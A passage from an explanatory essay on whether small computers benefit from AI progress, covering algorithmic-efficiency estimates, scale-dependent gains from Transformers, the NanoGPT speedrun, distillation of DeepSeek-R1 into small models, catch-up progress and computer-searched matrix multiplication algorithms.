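How far researchers can replace computation depends on how one measures computation. If every operation counts the same, the elasticity of substitution between the two is 2.58. If staff and computation also carry equal weight, cutting computation to a tenth would halve the effective research effort, and a company could make up for it with 2.5 times as many researchers. But Whitfill and Wu also measured computation by the number of experiments near full scale that it allows. Models had grown so fast that each such experiment became more expensive even though computation became cheaper. On this measure, the elasticity is about zero (the estimate is −0.10; a negative elasticity is impossible, but zero is within the margin of error). A tenth as many experiments would then mean a tenth as much effective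 research, however many researchers the company hired.

The data don't show which of the two estimates is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. That ratio comes from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong, because the assumption keeps the number of full-scale experiments constant. The ratio is also doubtful. OpenAI spent $3 billion on what it called "training", but Epoch AI estimates that its final runs cost only about $500 million, so much of that training was probably experimental too.

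Their second model also shows why small runs may not stay small. If a test with a thousandth of the final computation is reliable, a company can do a thousand tests with the computation of one full run. But if a thousandth is always the minimum, the tests have to grow along with the models. The computation in Barnett's catalogue grows more slowly than this would require, although he leaves out most of the later testing. One defender of small runs guesses that with a fifth of the computation, the same researchers would make progress about half as fast.

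For a modest machine, the required size depends on the program someone wants to build. The bird-naming program in the introductory example took 10¹⁸ FLOP to train. On the gaming PC, its developer could test a new technique in 17 minutes with a hundredth of that computation, or in 28 hours at full scale. The developer would not need to extrapolate from small models to large ones, because the final model is small enough to train at home.

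## Whether recent language-model progress helps small computers

Training a language model to a given level of performance takes far less computation than it did ten years ago. Someone who trains small models at home benefits only if the new techniques also work at that size. The best-known estimate of progress assumes that they do.

For that estimate, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. It compared them by loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. A loss of L means the model typically gives the correct piece a probability of about e⁻ᴸ, so a loss of 5.3 means one chance in 200 and a loss of 3.28 means one in 27.

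They fitted a formula in which the loss falls as the number of parameters N and the amount of training text D grow:

L = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

Each year has the same effect in the formula as a fixed percentage increase in N and D. The computation needed to reach a given loss therefore halves every 8.4 months, a reduction of about 20,000-fold in ten years. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 22,000-fold reduction from 2012 to 2023. The published version of Ho and colleagues' paper gives a wide 90% interval for the halving time, about 2 to 22 months.

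The formula gives every model of a given year the same percentage gain, whether it was trained on a laptop or in a data centre. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which the exponents could change, so that larger models could gain more, and these fitted the data almost as well. So we can't tell from their data whether small models shared in the progress. The economist Parker Whitfill also objects that developers with better techniques tend to use more computation, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate. Correcting for this might shrink the estimate about tenfold.

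### Removing one improvement at a time

Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments to try to explain the 22,000-fold gain. They took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older equivalent, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. The modern version needs about 10¹⁵ FLOP to reach that loss, which takes less than two minutes on a gaming PC that sustains 10¹³ FLOP/s.

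Most components made little difference. Different schedules for how fast the model learns changed the result by less than 5%. A newer activation function was 17% more efficient than its predecessor, and rotary position embedding was 44% more efficient than the method in the original Transformer. Rescaling the signals before each step instead of after it gave the largest gain from a change inside the Transformer, 87%.

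Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from the Transformer itself, implies that a modern Transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading type of language network before 2017. A direct comparison found it only 7.9 times as efficient. Similarly, reversing four later changes to the Transformer at once reduced efficiency by a factor of 1.33, although the separate tests implied 3.55. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that the parts of a modern model suit one another, so an old part does more harm in a new model than it did in the old one. Multiplying the gains reported in individual papers will therefore probably overstate the total.

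For improvements they could not easily test, they took estimates from other research: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text; 3 for better training data; and 1.6 for better ways of cutting text into pieces. With these included, the total for small models is about 76-fold, almost 300 times less than 22,000.

### A gain that grows with computation

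Much of the missing factor turned up when Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes. For each type, they fitted a curve to the lowest loss that a model could reach with compute C:

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

The 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that remains however good the model is, because nobody can predict text perfectly. With these exponents, the earlier formula for the compute-equivalent gain becomes

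f(C) = (C/C₀)^(1 − 0.067/0.093) = (C/C₀)^0.28,

where C₀, the amount at which the two types perform equally well, is about 9 × 10¹² FLOP. Below C₀, the LSTM is better. Above it, the Transformer's advantage nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in computation. The table below applies the formula to the gaming PC.

| Compute for the LSTM (FLOP) | Time on the gaming PC | Time for a Transformer with the same loss | Gain f(C) |
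|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 1 second | 1 second | 1 |
| 10¹⁶ | 17 minutes | 2 minutes | 7 |
| 10¹⁸ | 28 hours | 1 hour | 26 |
| 10²⁰ | 4 months | 30 hours | 94 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 41 years | 6 weeks | 370 |

Gundlach and colleagues report a gain of 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 and a gain of 29 at a lower loss. The rounded exponents used here give 6.8 instead of 7.9.

A gaming PC of the 2020s is thus powerful enough to benefit greatly from the Transformer, but older machines are not. The Sun workstation that trained LeCun's digit reader would have needed more than a year to perform C₀ operations, and until then its owner would have done at least as well with an LSTM. A 1990s home computer that managed 10 million FLOP/s would have performed C₀ operations in ten days, but even after a full year of training, the Transformer would have reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of three.

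### What the 3,360-fold gain consists of

Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a large training run in 2023. They estimate that an LSTM would need 3,360 times as much computation to match a modern Transformer trained with that amount. The first version of their paper gave the factor as 6,930, and the abstract they submitted to the ICML 2026 conference still does.

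A 3,360-fold gain is 11.7 doublings. The change from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for 8.5 of them, the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and text for 1.9, and everything else for 1.4. The first two changes, which both depend on scale, make up 88% of the doublings. The total gain still falls short of the 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Better data, many small innovations, or errors in the exponents might explain the difference.

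The 3,360 and the 370 in the last row of the table both concern 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The 3,360 is much larger because it is the extra computation an LSTM would need to catch up, while the 370 is a saving. The saving is even smaller on a small computer's budget.

The second change, from OpenAI's 2020 rule to DeepMind's Chinchilla rule, hardly affects training at home. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens (the pieces of text it processes) takes a number of operations, C, equal to about 6ND. A developer with a fixed amount of computation therefore has to choose between more parameters and more text. Under OpenAI's rule, often called the Kaplan rule after its first author, the number of parameters grows as C^0.73 and the number of tokens as C^0.27. Under the Chinchilla rule, the exponents are about 0.45 and 0.55. The figures below follow from the formulas that Gundlach and colleagues used.

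| Training compute (FLOP) | Kaplan rule | Chinchilla rule | Saving in computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 50 million parameters, 3.3 billion tokens | 81 million parameters, 2.1 billion tokens | 1.1-fold |
| 10²⁰ | 1.4 billion parameters, 12 billion tokens | 0.6 billion parameters, 26 billion tokens | 1.2-fold |
| 10²³ | 220 billion parameters, 75 billion tokens | 15 billion parameters, 1.1 trillion tokens | 7-fold |

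At 10¹⁸ FLOP, which takes the gaming PC a little over a day, the two rules perform almost equally well. At 10²³ FLOP, in the last row, the newer rule produces a model that predicts text better and has a fifteenth as many parameters. This matters to people who only want to run a model, because at two bytes per parameter the newer model takes up 29 gigabytes instead of 440, which is small enough for a well-equipped home computer.

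### How reliable is the extrapolation?

The largest Transformers in these experiments had about 29 million parameters. In Epoch AI's review of software progress, Anson Ho, the first author of the earlier estimate, points out that the runs used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and less than 10¹⁷ for the LSTMs, while the conclusions extend to 10²³ FLOP. The amount of scale dependence could change with scale, and he would like to see the experiments repeated with far more computation. He understands from Gundlach that the team had little computation available. The final experiments took three days on eight V100s.

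Over such a distance, small errors in the exponents greatly change the estimated gain. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents by 25% in each direction, keeping the measured losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The 3,360-fold gain then ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Better training settings might also improve the LSTM's results and narrow the gap, because researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers but have published little about large LSTMs.

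Published results from 2017 provide a rough check on the formula for f(C). *Rethinking LLM Advancement* compares the original Transformer with its rivals in translation. The smaller of Google's two main models took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and did at least as well as a rival that took 7.7 × 10¹⁹, a 23-fold gain. The larger model took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and roughly matched a group of networks that took 1.2 × 10²¹, a 52-fold gain. The formula predicts gains of about 87 and 190 at the rivals' budgets. Translation is a different task, and these rivals were more advanced than a plain LSTM, so the gains should be smaller. Still, the comparison confirms that the Transformer saves a lot of computation at a scale a gaming PC can handle. The PC could train the smaller Transformer in four days and its rival in three months.

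The same paper's 3.5-fold gain from FlashAttention, rotary position embedding and layer normalisation also came from a small model. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes the model as a reduced version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. The techniques the team had classed as compute-dependent made its smaller models worse, but matched the older methods as the models grew.

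Josephson nevertheless guesses that compute-dependent techniques account for about 99% of the total gain so far. He acknowledges that the team classified the techniques partly from the literature, without testing each one at many scales. By both his figure and the 88% above, a few scale-dependent changes produced most of the gain, but both figures depend heavily on the Transformer's advantage in models much larger than either team trained.

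### Progress with a fixed amount of computation

Someone who keeps the same computer for ten years cannot increase their computing power as the industry does. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) compares efficiency gains with growing and fixed training budgets, using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold by 2025 when training budgets grew as they actually did, but only 155-fold with a fixed budget of 10¹⁸ FLOP.

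Forethought takes both figures to cover 2017 to 2025, which means efficiency doubles every 13 months with a fixed budget, compared with every seven months otherwise. But *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, by one of the researchers behind the original experiments, spreads the 155-fold gain over 2012 to 2023, which works out to 1.58-fold per year, or a doubling every 18 months. On either reading, most of the gain comes from the Transformer, without which progress on a fixed budget would have been much slower.

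Growing budgets can even make it look as if developers have invented better methods. Suppose they train the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with more computation. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its efficiency seems to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs. But its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of two, and a person with a fixed budget would see no improvement.

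The factor of two for mixture-of-experts models may be too simple. Forethought cites one study that found a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP, and in both the gain grew with computation. If these studies are right, small models have benefited less from this technique than large ones. By contrast, someone training at home could gain more from carefully filtering the training text than a large company would. According to another study Forethought cites, filtering helps when computation is scarce, but a developer with enough computation does best with no filtering at all.

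### The NanoGPT contest

The public contest *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) shows how much people can improve a small model. Contestants train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text, as fast as possible, on eight H100s. They may change almost everything except the text and its order, and must repeat their runs often enough to show that a record isn't luck. The starting point was Karpathy's 2024 copy of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters.

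| Date | Record time |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes |
| October 2024 (first record with the Muon optimizer) | 24.9 minutes |
| November 2024 | 4.7 minutes |
| January 2025 | 2.9 minutes |
| Autumn 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| March 2026 | 86 seconds |
| June 2026 | 77 seconds |

The NanoGPT speedrun record stayed near three minutes for the first half of 2025. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* attributes the next drop to changes that mostly had not appeared elsewhere. Wang (2026) credits the June 2026 record of 77.34 seconds to the company Recursive, which used AI to find the improvement. In total, training became 35 times faster in about two years.

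Most of this speed-up should carry over to a home computer. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that nearly all of it came from doing fewer operations, and that using the hardware better contributed only a factor of 1.1. At six operations per parameter per token, Karpathy's version took 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which would take the gaming PC nearly nine days. By early 2025, contestants needed 0.73 billion tokens instead of 10 billion, which would cut the PC's time to 15 hours. If the later improvements work equally well on the PC, training would now take six or seven hours.

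The contest's 35-fold gain in two years includes some older progress. Karpathy's version kept much of GPT-2's 2019 design, so contestants spent the early months adding techniques that other people had already published. Spread over the seven years since GPT-2, the gain comes to about 1.6-fold per year, close to the 1.58-fold per year from Gundlach's experiments. The two agree less well for 2019 to 2023, the years that both sets of data cover. The experiments predict a 2.85-fold gain for that period, while the contest's rate implies 6.77-fold. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* suggests that the experiments probably missed some innovations, and that contestants found tricks that work only for this task or this size of model.

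Jordan expects some of the contest's techniques to fail in large models, but that is no drawback for someone who wants a small one. He applied the methods of October 2024 to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which then matched GPT-2's largest version for $233 instead of $576, a 2.5-fold saving. On the small model, the same methods were about 3.5 times faster than the starting point. The two figures use different measures of quality, but neither is evidence that these improvements need a large model.

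### Did small experiments find the improvements?

METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, sorted the contest's first 77 records by the origin of their ideas. Techniques that contestants took directly from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7 to the 31-fold gain up to March 2026, while techniques they adapted contributed a factor of 3.0 and techniques they invented a factor of 1.6. So the contest is better evidence that small models benefit from known techniques than that small experiments can discover new ones. Inventions did become more common, however, rising from one of the first 20 records (Muon) to a third of the later ones.

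Muon is an optimizer, a rule for adjusting a model's parameters during training. Many optimizers treat each parameter separately. Muon treats the adjustments to a whole layer as a table of numbers and rescales it so that no direction of change dominates the others. Calculating this exactly would be too slow, so Muon approximates it with five rounds of multiplication. Jordan reports that Muon reaches the same loss with about two-thirds as much text and adds less than 2% to the running time. Muon built on a theoretical paper by Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse, and Jordan's group worked out many of the details in an earlier speed contest for small image-recognition networks. Developers have since used it in Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese language models, so an improvement found with theory and small models also works in very large ones.

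The records don't show how many attempts failed, but a recent experiment suggests how much testing the last small gains can take. One version of the contest aims for the fewest training steps and allows changes only to the optimizer and a few settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that two AI programs worked on this problem for two weeks. They did about 10,000 runs, used 14,000 hours of processor time on H200s (a later version of the H100), and reduced the number of steps by 2%, from 2,990 to 2,930. Based on the speed that Karpathy's version reached on each H100, the gaming PC would need about 55 years for the same search.

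### Better training text

The contest keeps the training text fixed, and Gundlach and colleagues did no experiments of their own on training text, so both may miss a large part of the progress. Anson Ho's best guess is that recent software progress has been about tenfold a year, and he doubts that design changes alone could explain it. In Epoch AI's review, he cites the researcher Beren Millidge's argument that most of the gain comes from better data, including text written by other models. He also notes that models improved during 2025 although training budgets grew little, which is easier to explain by better data than by techniques that depend on scale.

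Karpathy's copies of GPT-2 suggest that better text can help small models at least as much as large ones. On a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, his copy of the largest GPT-2 matched the original after training on fewer than 30 billion tokens, compared with an estimated 100 billion for the original. His copy of the smallest needed fewer than 10 billion to match its original. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* attributes only part of this gain to text quality, roughly two- to fourfold, because OpenAI probably trained on a smaller collection many times and Karpathy's text may happen to suit the test.

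Better text and better techniques have made GPT-2 cheap to reproduce. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's estimate that OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training the largest version in 2019. Using improvements from the NanoGPT contest, Karpathy can now train a slightly better model in three hours on eight H100s for $73. Cheaper hardware accounts for roughly a tenfold reduction in cost. On the gaming PC, OpenAI's original run would take more than six years. Karpathy's would take about five weeks if the model fits in the PC's memory, again assuming the speed per H100 of his first version.

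## Small language models taught by large ones

Some of the better text used to train small models now comes from larger ones. The larger model, called the teacher, takes far more computation to train than the small one, called the student. Part of what the teacher learned ends up in the student's parameters, so a gaming PC can run a model that it could not have produced.

### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

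Ordinary training adjusts a language model's parameters to make the next token in the training text more likely. If "She poured the tea into a" is followed by "cup", training treats "cup" as right and every other word, including "mug", as wrong.

In distillation, as researchers originally defined it, the teacher reads the same passage and gives every possible next token a probability, perhaps 70% for "cup" and 20% for "mug". The program compares them with the student's and calculates

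loss = −Σ p(a) log q(a),

where p(a) is the teacher's probability for token a, q(a) is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The loss is smallest when the two agree. If the student gives "mug" 10%, ordinary training lowers that figure, while distillation raises it. One passage can thus teach the student what it would otherwise have to learn from many passages about tea. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, list several competing explanations for why this works. One is that the teacher's probabilities contain less noise than the text does.

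### Learning from written answers

A developer can also train the student on text the teacher writes, which doesn't require access to the teacher's probabilities. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a well-known example. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem in writing before it answers.

DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. The model attempted each problem 16 times, a program checked the final answers, and training made the successful attempts more likely. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts in all. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

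To make training data for the students, the researchers had a partly trained version of R1 solve each problem several times, and kept only solutions that were correct and readable. This produced about 600,000 solutions, and they added 200,000 samples of other kinds, such as translations. They then trained six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on two or three passes through this collection. The students learned to predict the next token of R1's answers, without any reinforcement learning.

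A large model can also help by filtering existing web pages into good and bad ones. The student then trains on text that people wrote, and the large model contributes at most one yes or no per page. The teacher contributes more when it writes answers, which contain thousands of tokens, or when the student is distilled on its probabilities, which come as a full set for every token. Developers often combine these methods. DeepSeek, for instance, used another of its models to judge whether some of R1's answers were correct.

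People could have written the 600,000 solutions, but at an hour each, that would have taken one person 300 years of full-time work. DeepSeek used 5,000 processor-hours to create its training samples. *DeepSeek-R1* also reports that student models do consistently better when trained on a good teacher model's answers than on text written by people.

### The same model with and without a teacher

DeepSeek's researchers also tried reinforcement learning directly on Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model they had used for one of the students. Learning from R1's answers worked better, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025).

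| Test | 32B model, own reinforcement learning | 32B model, R1's answers | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (easier mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% |

R1's answers closed 78% of the gap to R1 on AIME, but only 43% on the science questions, where factual knowledge matters more.

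The direct method ran for more than 10,000 steps of 512 attempts each. If those attempts were as long as R1's answers, generating them and learning from them took about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, more than three times what the student needed to learn from R1. The small model apparently learned less effectively from trial and error than the large one did, and the student could skip trial and error because R1 had already done it.

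But this was one attempt with one training procedure, so it can't show that a 32-billion-parameter model is unable to find R1's methods by itself. A better procedure might have narrowed the gap. The researchers also trained the students without reinforcement learning, although they expected it to improve them substantially, so a student of this size could probably score higher than 72.6%.

### When a teacher saves computation

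Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, studied whether distillation still pays once the teacher's cost is counted. Developers had reported conflicting results, with several companies getting better small models from distillation and one group getting worse ones. The team trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text, and used the results to predict a student's loss. They distilled on probabilities throughout. The total computation is roughly

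6NₛDₛ + 2NₜDₛ + 6NₜDₜ,

where Nₛ and Nₜ are the numbers of parameters in the student and the teacher, and Dₛ and Dₜ are the numbers of tokens that each trains on. The first term is the student's training, the second is the teacher's work in producing probabilities for the student's text, and the third is the teacher's own training.

Training a student with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Running a teacher with 7 billion parameters on those tokens takes another 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and training the teacher on 140 billion tokens takes 5.9 × 10²¹. With the same total compute, a developer could train the student without a teacher on about a trillion tokens of ordinary text, over 50 times as many.

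Busbridge and colleagues find that if a new teacher would serve only one student, using all the computation to train the student in the ordinary way always produces a better model. If the teacher already exists or has other uses, distillation produces the better model until ordinary training catches up, which takes more computation for larger students. If the developer has plenty of text and computation, distillation is therefore less likely to be worthwhile for a model small enough for a phone than for one that fills a graphics card.

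As teachers improve, their students eventually get worse, because a very capable teacher's predictions are too hard for a small student to imitate. When a developer has to train and run the teacher for a single student, the best teacher is only slightly larger than the student.

This is good evidence that a small model doesn't need a teacher to become good at predicting text. But in the example, training without a teacher takes a trillion tokens, which would take the gaming PC about 20 years, so it still requires heavy computation. These conclusions also come from a formula that predicts loss, so they may not apply to R1's students, which were trained on selected solutions to hard problems and tested on reasoning.

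### A ledger for one student

R1's 32-billion-parameter student can run on a good gaming card, and it is documented well enough to roughly estimate the computation behind it. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The student's 800,000 training samples average 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion in all. R1 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so generating the samples took about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, not counting the solutions the researchers discarded. Alibaba had already trained Qwen2.5-32B on about 18 trillion tokens before DeepSeek used it for the student.

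| Item | FLOP, teacher with one student | FLOP per student, teacher with a thousand |
|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 4 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²¹ |
| Writing the samples | 3 × 10²⁰ | 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Training the student on the samples | 2 × 10²¹ | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Alibaba's earlier training of the student | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Total | 7.5 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Time on one gaming PC | 24,000 years | 11,000 years |

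Dividing the teacher's computation among a thousand students only halves the total per student, because the student had already taken almost as much computation as the teacher before the teacher was used to train it. If a thousand developers also shared Alibaba's model, each one's share would fall to about 10²² FLOP, or 30 years on the PC. Either way, somebody has to do nearly all of the full computation before the first student exists.

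Generating a 5,355-token answer with the student takes 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, or 34 seconds of arithmetic on the PC. The computation used to train R1 would be enough to generate about 12 billion such answers.

The last step can also take little computation. Training R1's smallest student, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on the 800,000 samples would take the gaming PC less than four months. The owner of a modest machine could therefore do this training at home, given a pretrained student model and R1's answers.

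DeepSeek's researchers tried their method on a model with 30 billion parameters before using it on the full-sized one. Reinforcement learning and generating samples for R1 then took 147,000 processor-hours, worth about $294,000. That figure excludes the earlier experiments and the much larger cost of the base model.

### What runs on a gaming card or a phone

A developer can usually store each parameter in four bits with little loss of quality. The 32-billion-parameter student then takes up about 16 gigabytes and fits on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. The students with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters are small enough for a good phone.

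| Model | Memory at four bits | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 336 GB | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| 32B student | 16 GB | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| 14B student | 7 GB | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| 7B student | 3.5 GB | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| 1.5B student | 0.75 GB | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o, May 2024 | not published | 9.3% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

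In January 2025, a phone could run a model that roughly matched the GPT-4o of eight months earlier on science questions and beat it at mathematics and programming. The 32-billion-parameter student also beat o1-mini, a reasoning model OpenAI had released four months earlier, on all three tests (o1-mini scored 63.6% on AIME).

Part of this success comes from using more compute at run time. On a set of competition problems from 2024, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, while GPT-4o's entire responses averaged 711. The students learned to write at similar length. A gaming card that reads a terabyte per second would need more than two minutes to write as much as R1 did, because it has to read all 16 gigabytes of parameters for each token.

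These models are now nearly two years old. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best models that could run on a single gaming graphics card matched the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier. In April 2026 it found that open models of all sizes still trailed the leading models by a roughly constant time. If the same is true of models that fit on one card, a gaming PC in October 2026 can run a model that does about as well on tests as the leading models from some point between October 2025 and April 2026. The lag is probably longer in everyday use. Epoch AI warns that developers may tune distilled models for particular tests, and that small models often do worse on tasks that need a lot of factual knowledge. It also doubts that a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities.

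Several developers of small models say they used a larger teacher. Google's Gemma, Nvidia's Minitron and Apple's AFM, a family that includes a model for phones, were all pretrained with distillation, according to Busbridge and colleagues. Other companies don't say whether they used a teacher, so a small model without an acknowledged one may still have had one.

### Small models without a teacher

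DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, without using R1's outputs, and it scored 47% on AIME, five times GPT-4o's score. This is a partial counterexample to the claim that small models must learn from larger ones. It is only partial because the model was built on Qwen2.5, and Alibaba had used larger Qwen models to write some of Qwen2.5's training text.

Meta's Llama 3.1 8B is a cleaner example of a small model trained without a teacher, at least in pretraining. Ho, Denain and colleagues write in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that, as far as they know, the smaller Llama 3.1 models were not distilled. Meta instead trained the 8B model on about 15 trillion tokens, and afterwards used its largest model to improve the small ones. Pretraining alone took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, or 2,300 years on the gaming PC. A small model can thus become useful without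 a teacher, but developers have used an enormous amount of training to achieve this.

It is harder to measure how much computation a teacher saves. Epoch AI estimates that learning from R1 gave Qwen models the GPQA scores of models with several times as much pretraining computation, and the MATH scores of models with hundreds of times as much or more. The gap suggests that the Qwen models learned some skills from R1 much better than others.

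Evidence on broader ability suggests smaller savings. Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training method, so it contributed at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models may have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, and people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that a teacher can reduce the computation needed for broad ability several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

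### How fast small models catch up

Researchers use the term "catch-up progress" for how quickly models trained with less computation match older models trained with more. The usual measurements count only the newer model's own training computation, so any gain from a teacher model appears to come from a better method.

Ho and colleagues combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They assumed that

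capability = k log(training compute) + b,

where k describes how much extra computation helps and b describes the quality of the methods and data. They estimated k by comparing models of different sizes within each generation of Llama, which share the same methods, and then measured how fast b rose among the most capable models. With k at 0.168 and b rising by 0.297 a year, the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, every year. The estimate is very uncertain, because the three generations of Llama give values of k that imply anything from no progress to a 50-fold gain. It also assumes the same rate of progress for large and small models, so it can't detect scale-dependent gains.

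Ho and colleagues left out models they knew to be distilled, to keep teachers from distorting the result. When they put these back in, the rate was about fivefold a year, slightly lower than before. This small change does not show that teachers contribute little to measured progress, because the calculation follows the most capable models at each date, and distilled models are often smaller, cheaper versions of those. The team also could not identify every distilled model. They think OpenAI's o3 may have learned partly from GPT-4.5, for example, and that many recent models trained on unknown amounts of text from other models.

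As a check, they looked for later models that reached the same capability with less computation. The median saving was about tenfold a year, but the estimates ranged from twofold to 400-fold. Such comparisons depend heavily on which models are available. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the training compute. Compounded over twelve months, that would be a gain of more than 200 million-fold.

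MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published in December 2025 by a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, gives a higher rate. Its median is 16-fold a year, so the computation needed halves every 2.9 months. Despite the title, the author expects about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold. In the comments, a critic calls the rate an overestimate, partly because developers increasingly tune models for the tests and because later models more often have reasoning training. The author replies that reasoning training is itself algorithmic progress, but concedes that the comparison may be unfair if a model saves training compute by using more at run time. R1's students save training compute in this way.

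By a rough calculation, a single fivefold saving from distillation over three years would multiply the measured annual rate by about 1.7. Without that saving, MIRI's 16-fold annual rate would fall to about ninefold, which is still very fast. The true effect could be larger, because developers can distill again whenever a better teacher appears, and the saving on narrow tests such as MATH is much greater than fivefold.

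The problem is clearest with R1's students, because DeepSeek released them together with R1. Training Qwen2.5-32B had taken nearly as much computation as training R1. Additional training, which increased that computation by less than a tenth of a percent, then brought its AIME score close to R1's. Someone who counts only the student's computation would see a large improvement in efficiency, although the training method was ordinary and the new ability came from R1's answers.

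## Algorithms and code found by computer search

R1's students depend on billions of stored numbers that only heavy computation could produce. A computer search can produce something much shorter, such as a list of a few dozen arithmetic steps, which anybody can check and run on a small machine. Researchers have searched especially hard for better ways to multiply matrices. Neural networks spend most of their arithmetic on this operation, and graphics and physics programs use it heavily, so even a small saving can justify a long search.

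### Seven multiplications instead of eight

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. The schoolbook method computes each entry of a product by multiplying the numbers in a row of the first matrix by the matching numbers in a column of the second, then adding the results. For two 2×2 matrices, the top left entry is c₁₁ = a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁. Computing all four entries takes eight multiplications and four additions.

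In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to manage with seven multiplications:

m₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)

m₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁

m₃ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂)

m₄ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁)

m₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂

m₆ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂)

m₇ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)

The entries of the product are then c₁₁ = m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇, c₁₂ = m₃ + m₅, c₂₁ = m₂ + m₄ and c₂₂ = m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆.

This method takes 18 additions and subtractions instead of four, so it doesn't help with single numbers. But the entries can also be matrices, and multiplying two large matrices takes far longer than adding them. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so using the method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, compared with 64 by the schoolbook method. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, using it at all ten levels reduces the number of multiplications from 1.07 billion to 282 million.

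Strassen worked this out by hand. In 1976, Julian Laderman reduced the multiplications for 3×3 matrices from 27 to 23, also by hand. Nobody has found a scheme of this kind with 22, by hand or by computer.

### AlphaTensor

Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the search into a single-player game. For 4×4 matrices, a 16 × 16 × 16 table of zeros and ones records which products of two entries are summed to give each entry of the answer. Each multiplication in a scheme, such as Strassen's m₁, contributes a simple pattern to this table, and the scheme is correct if its patterns add up to the table. Each move subtracts one pattern from the table, and the game ends when only zeros remain. The number of moves is the number of multiplications in the scheme.

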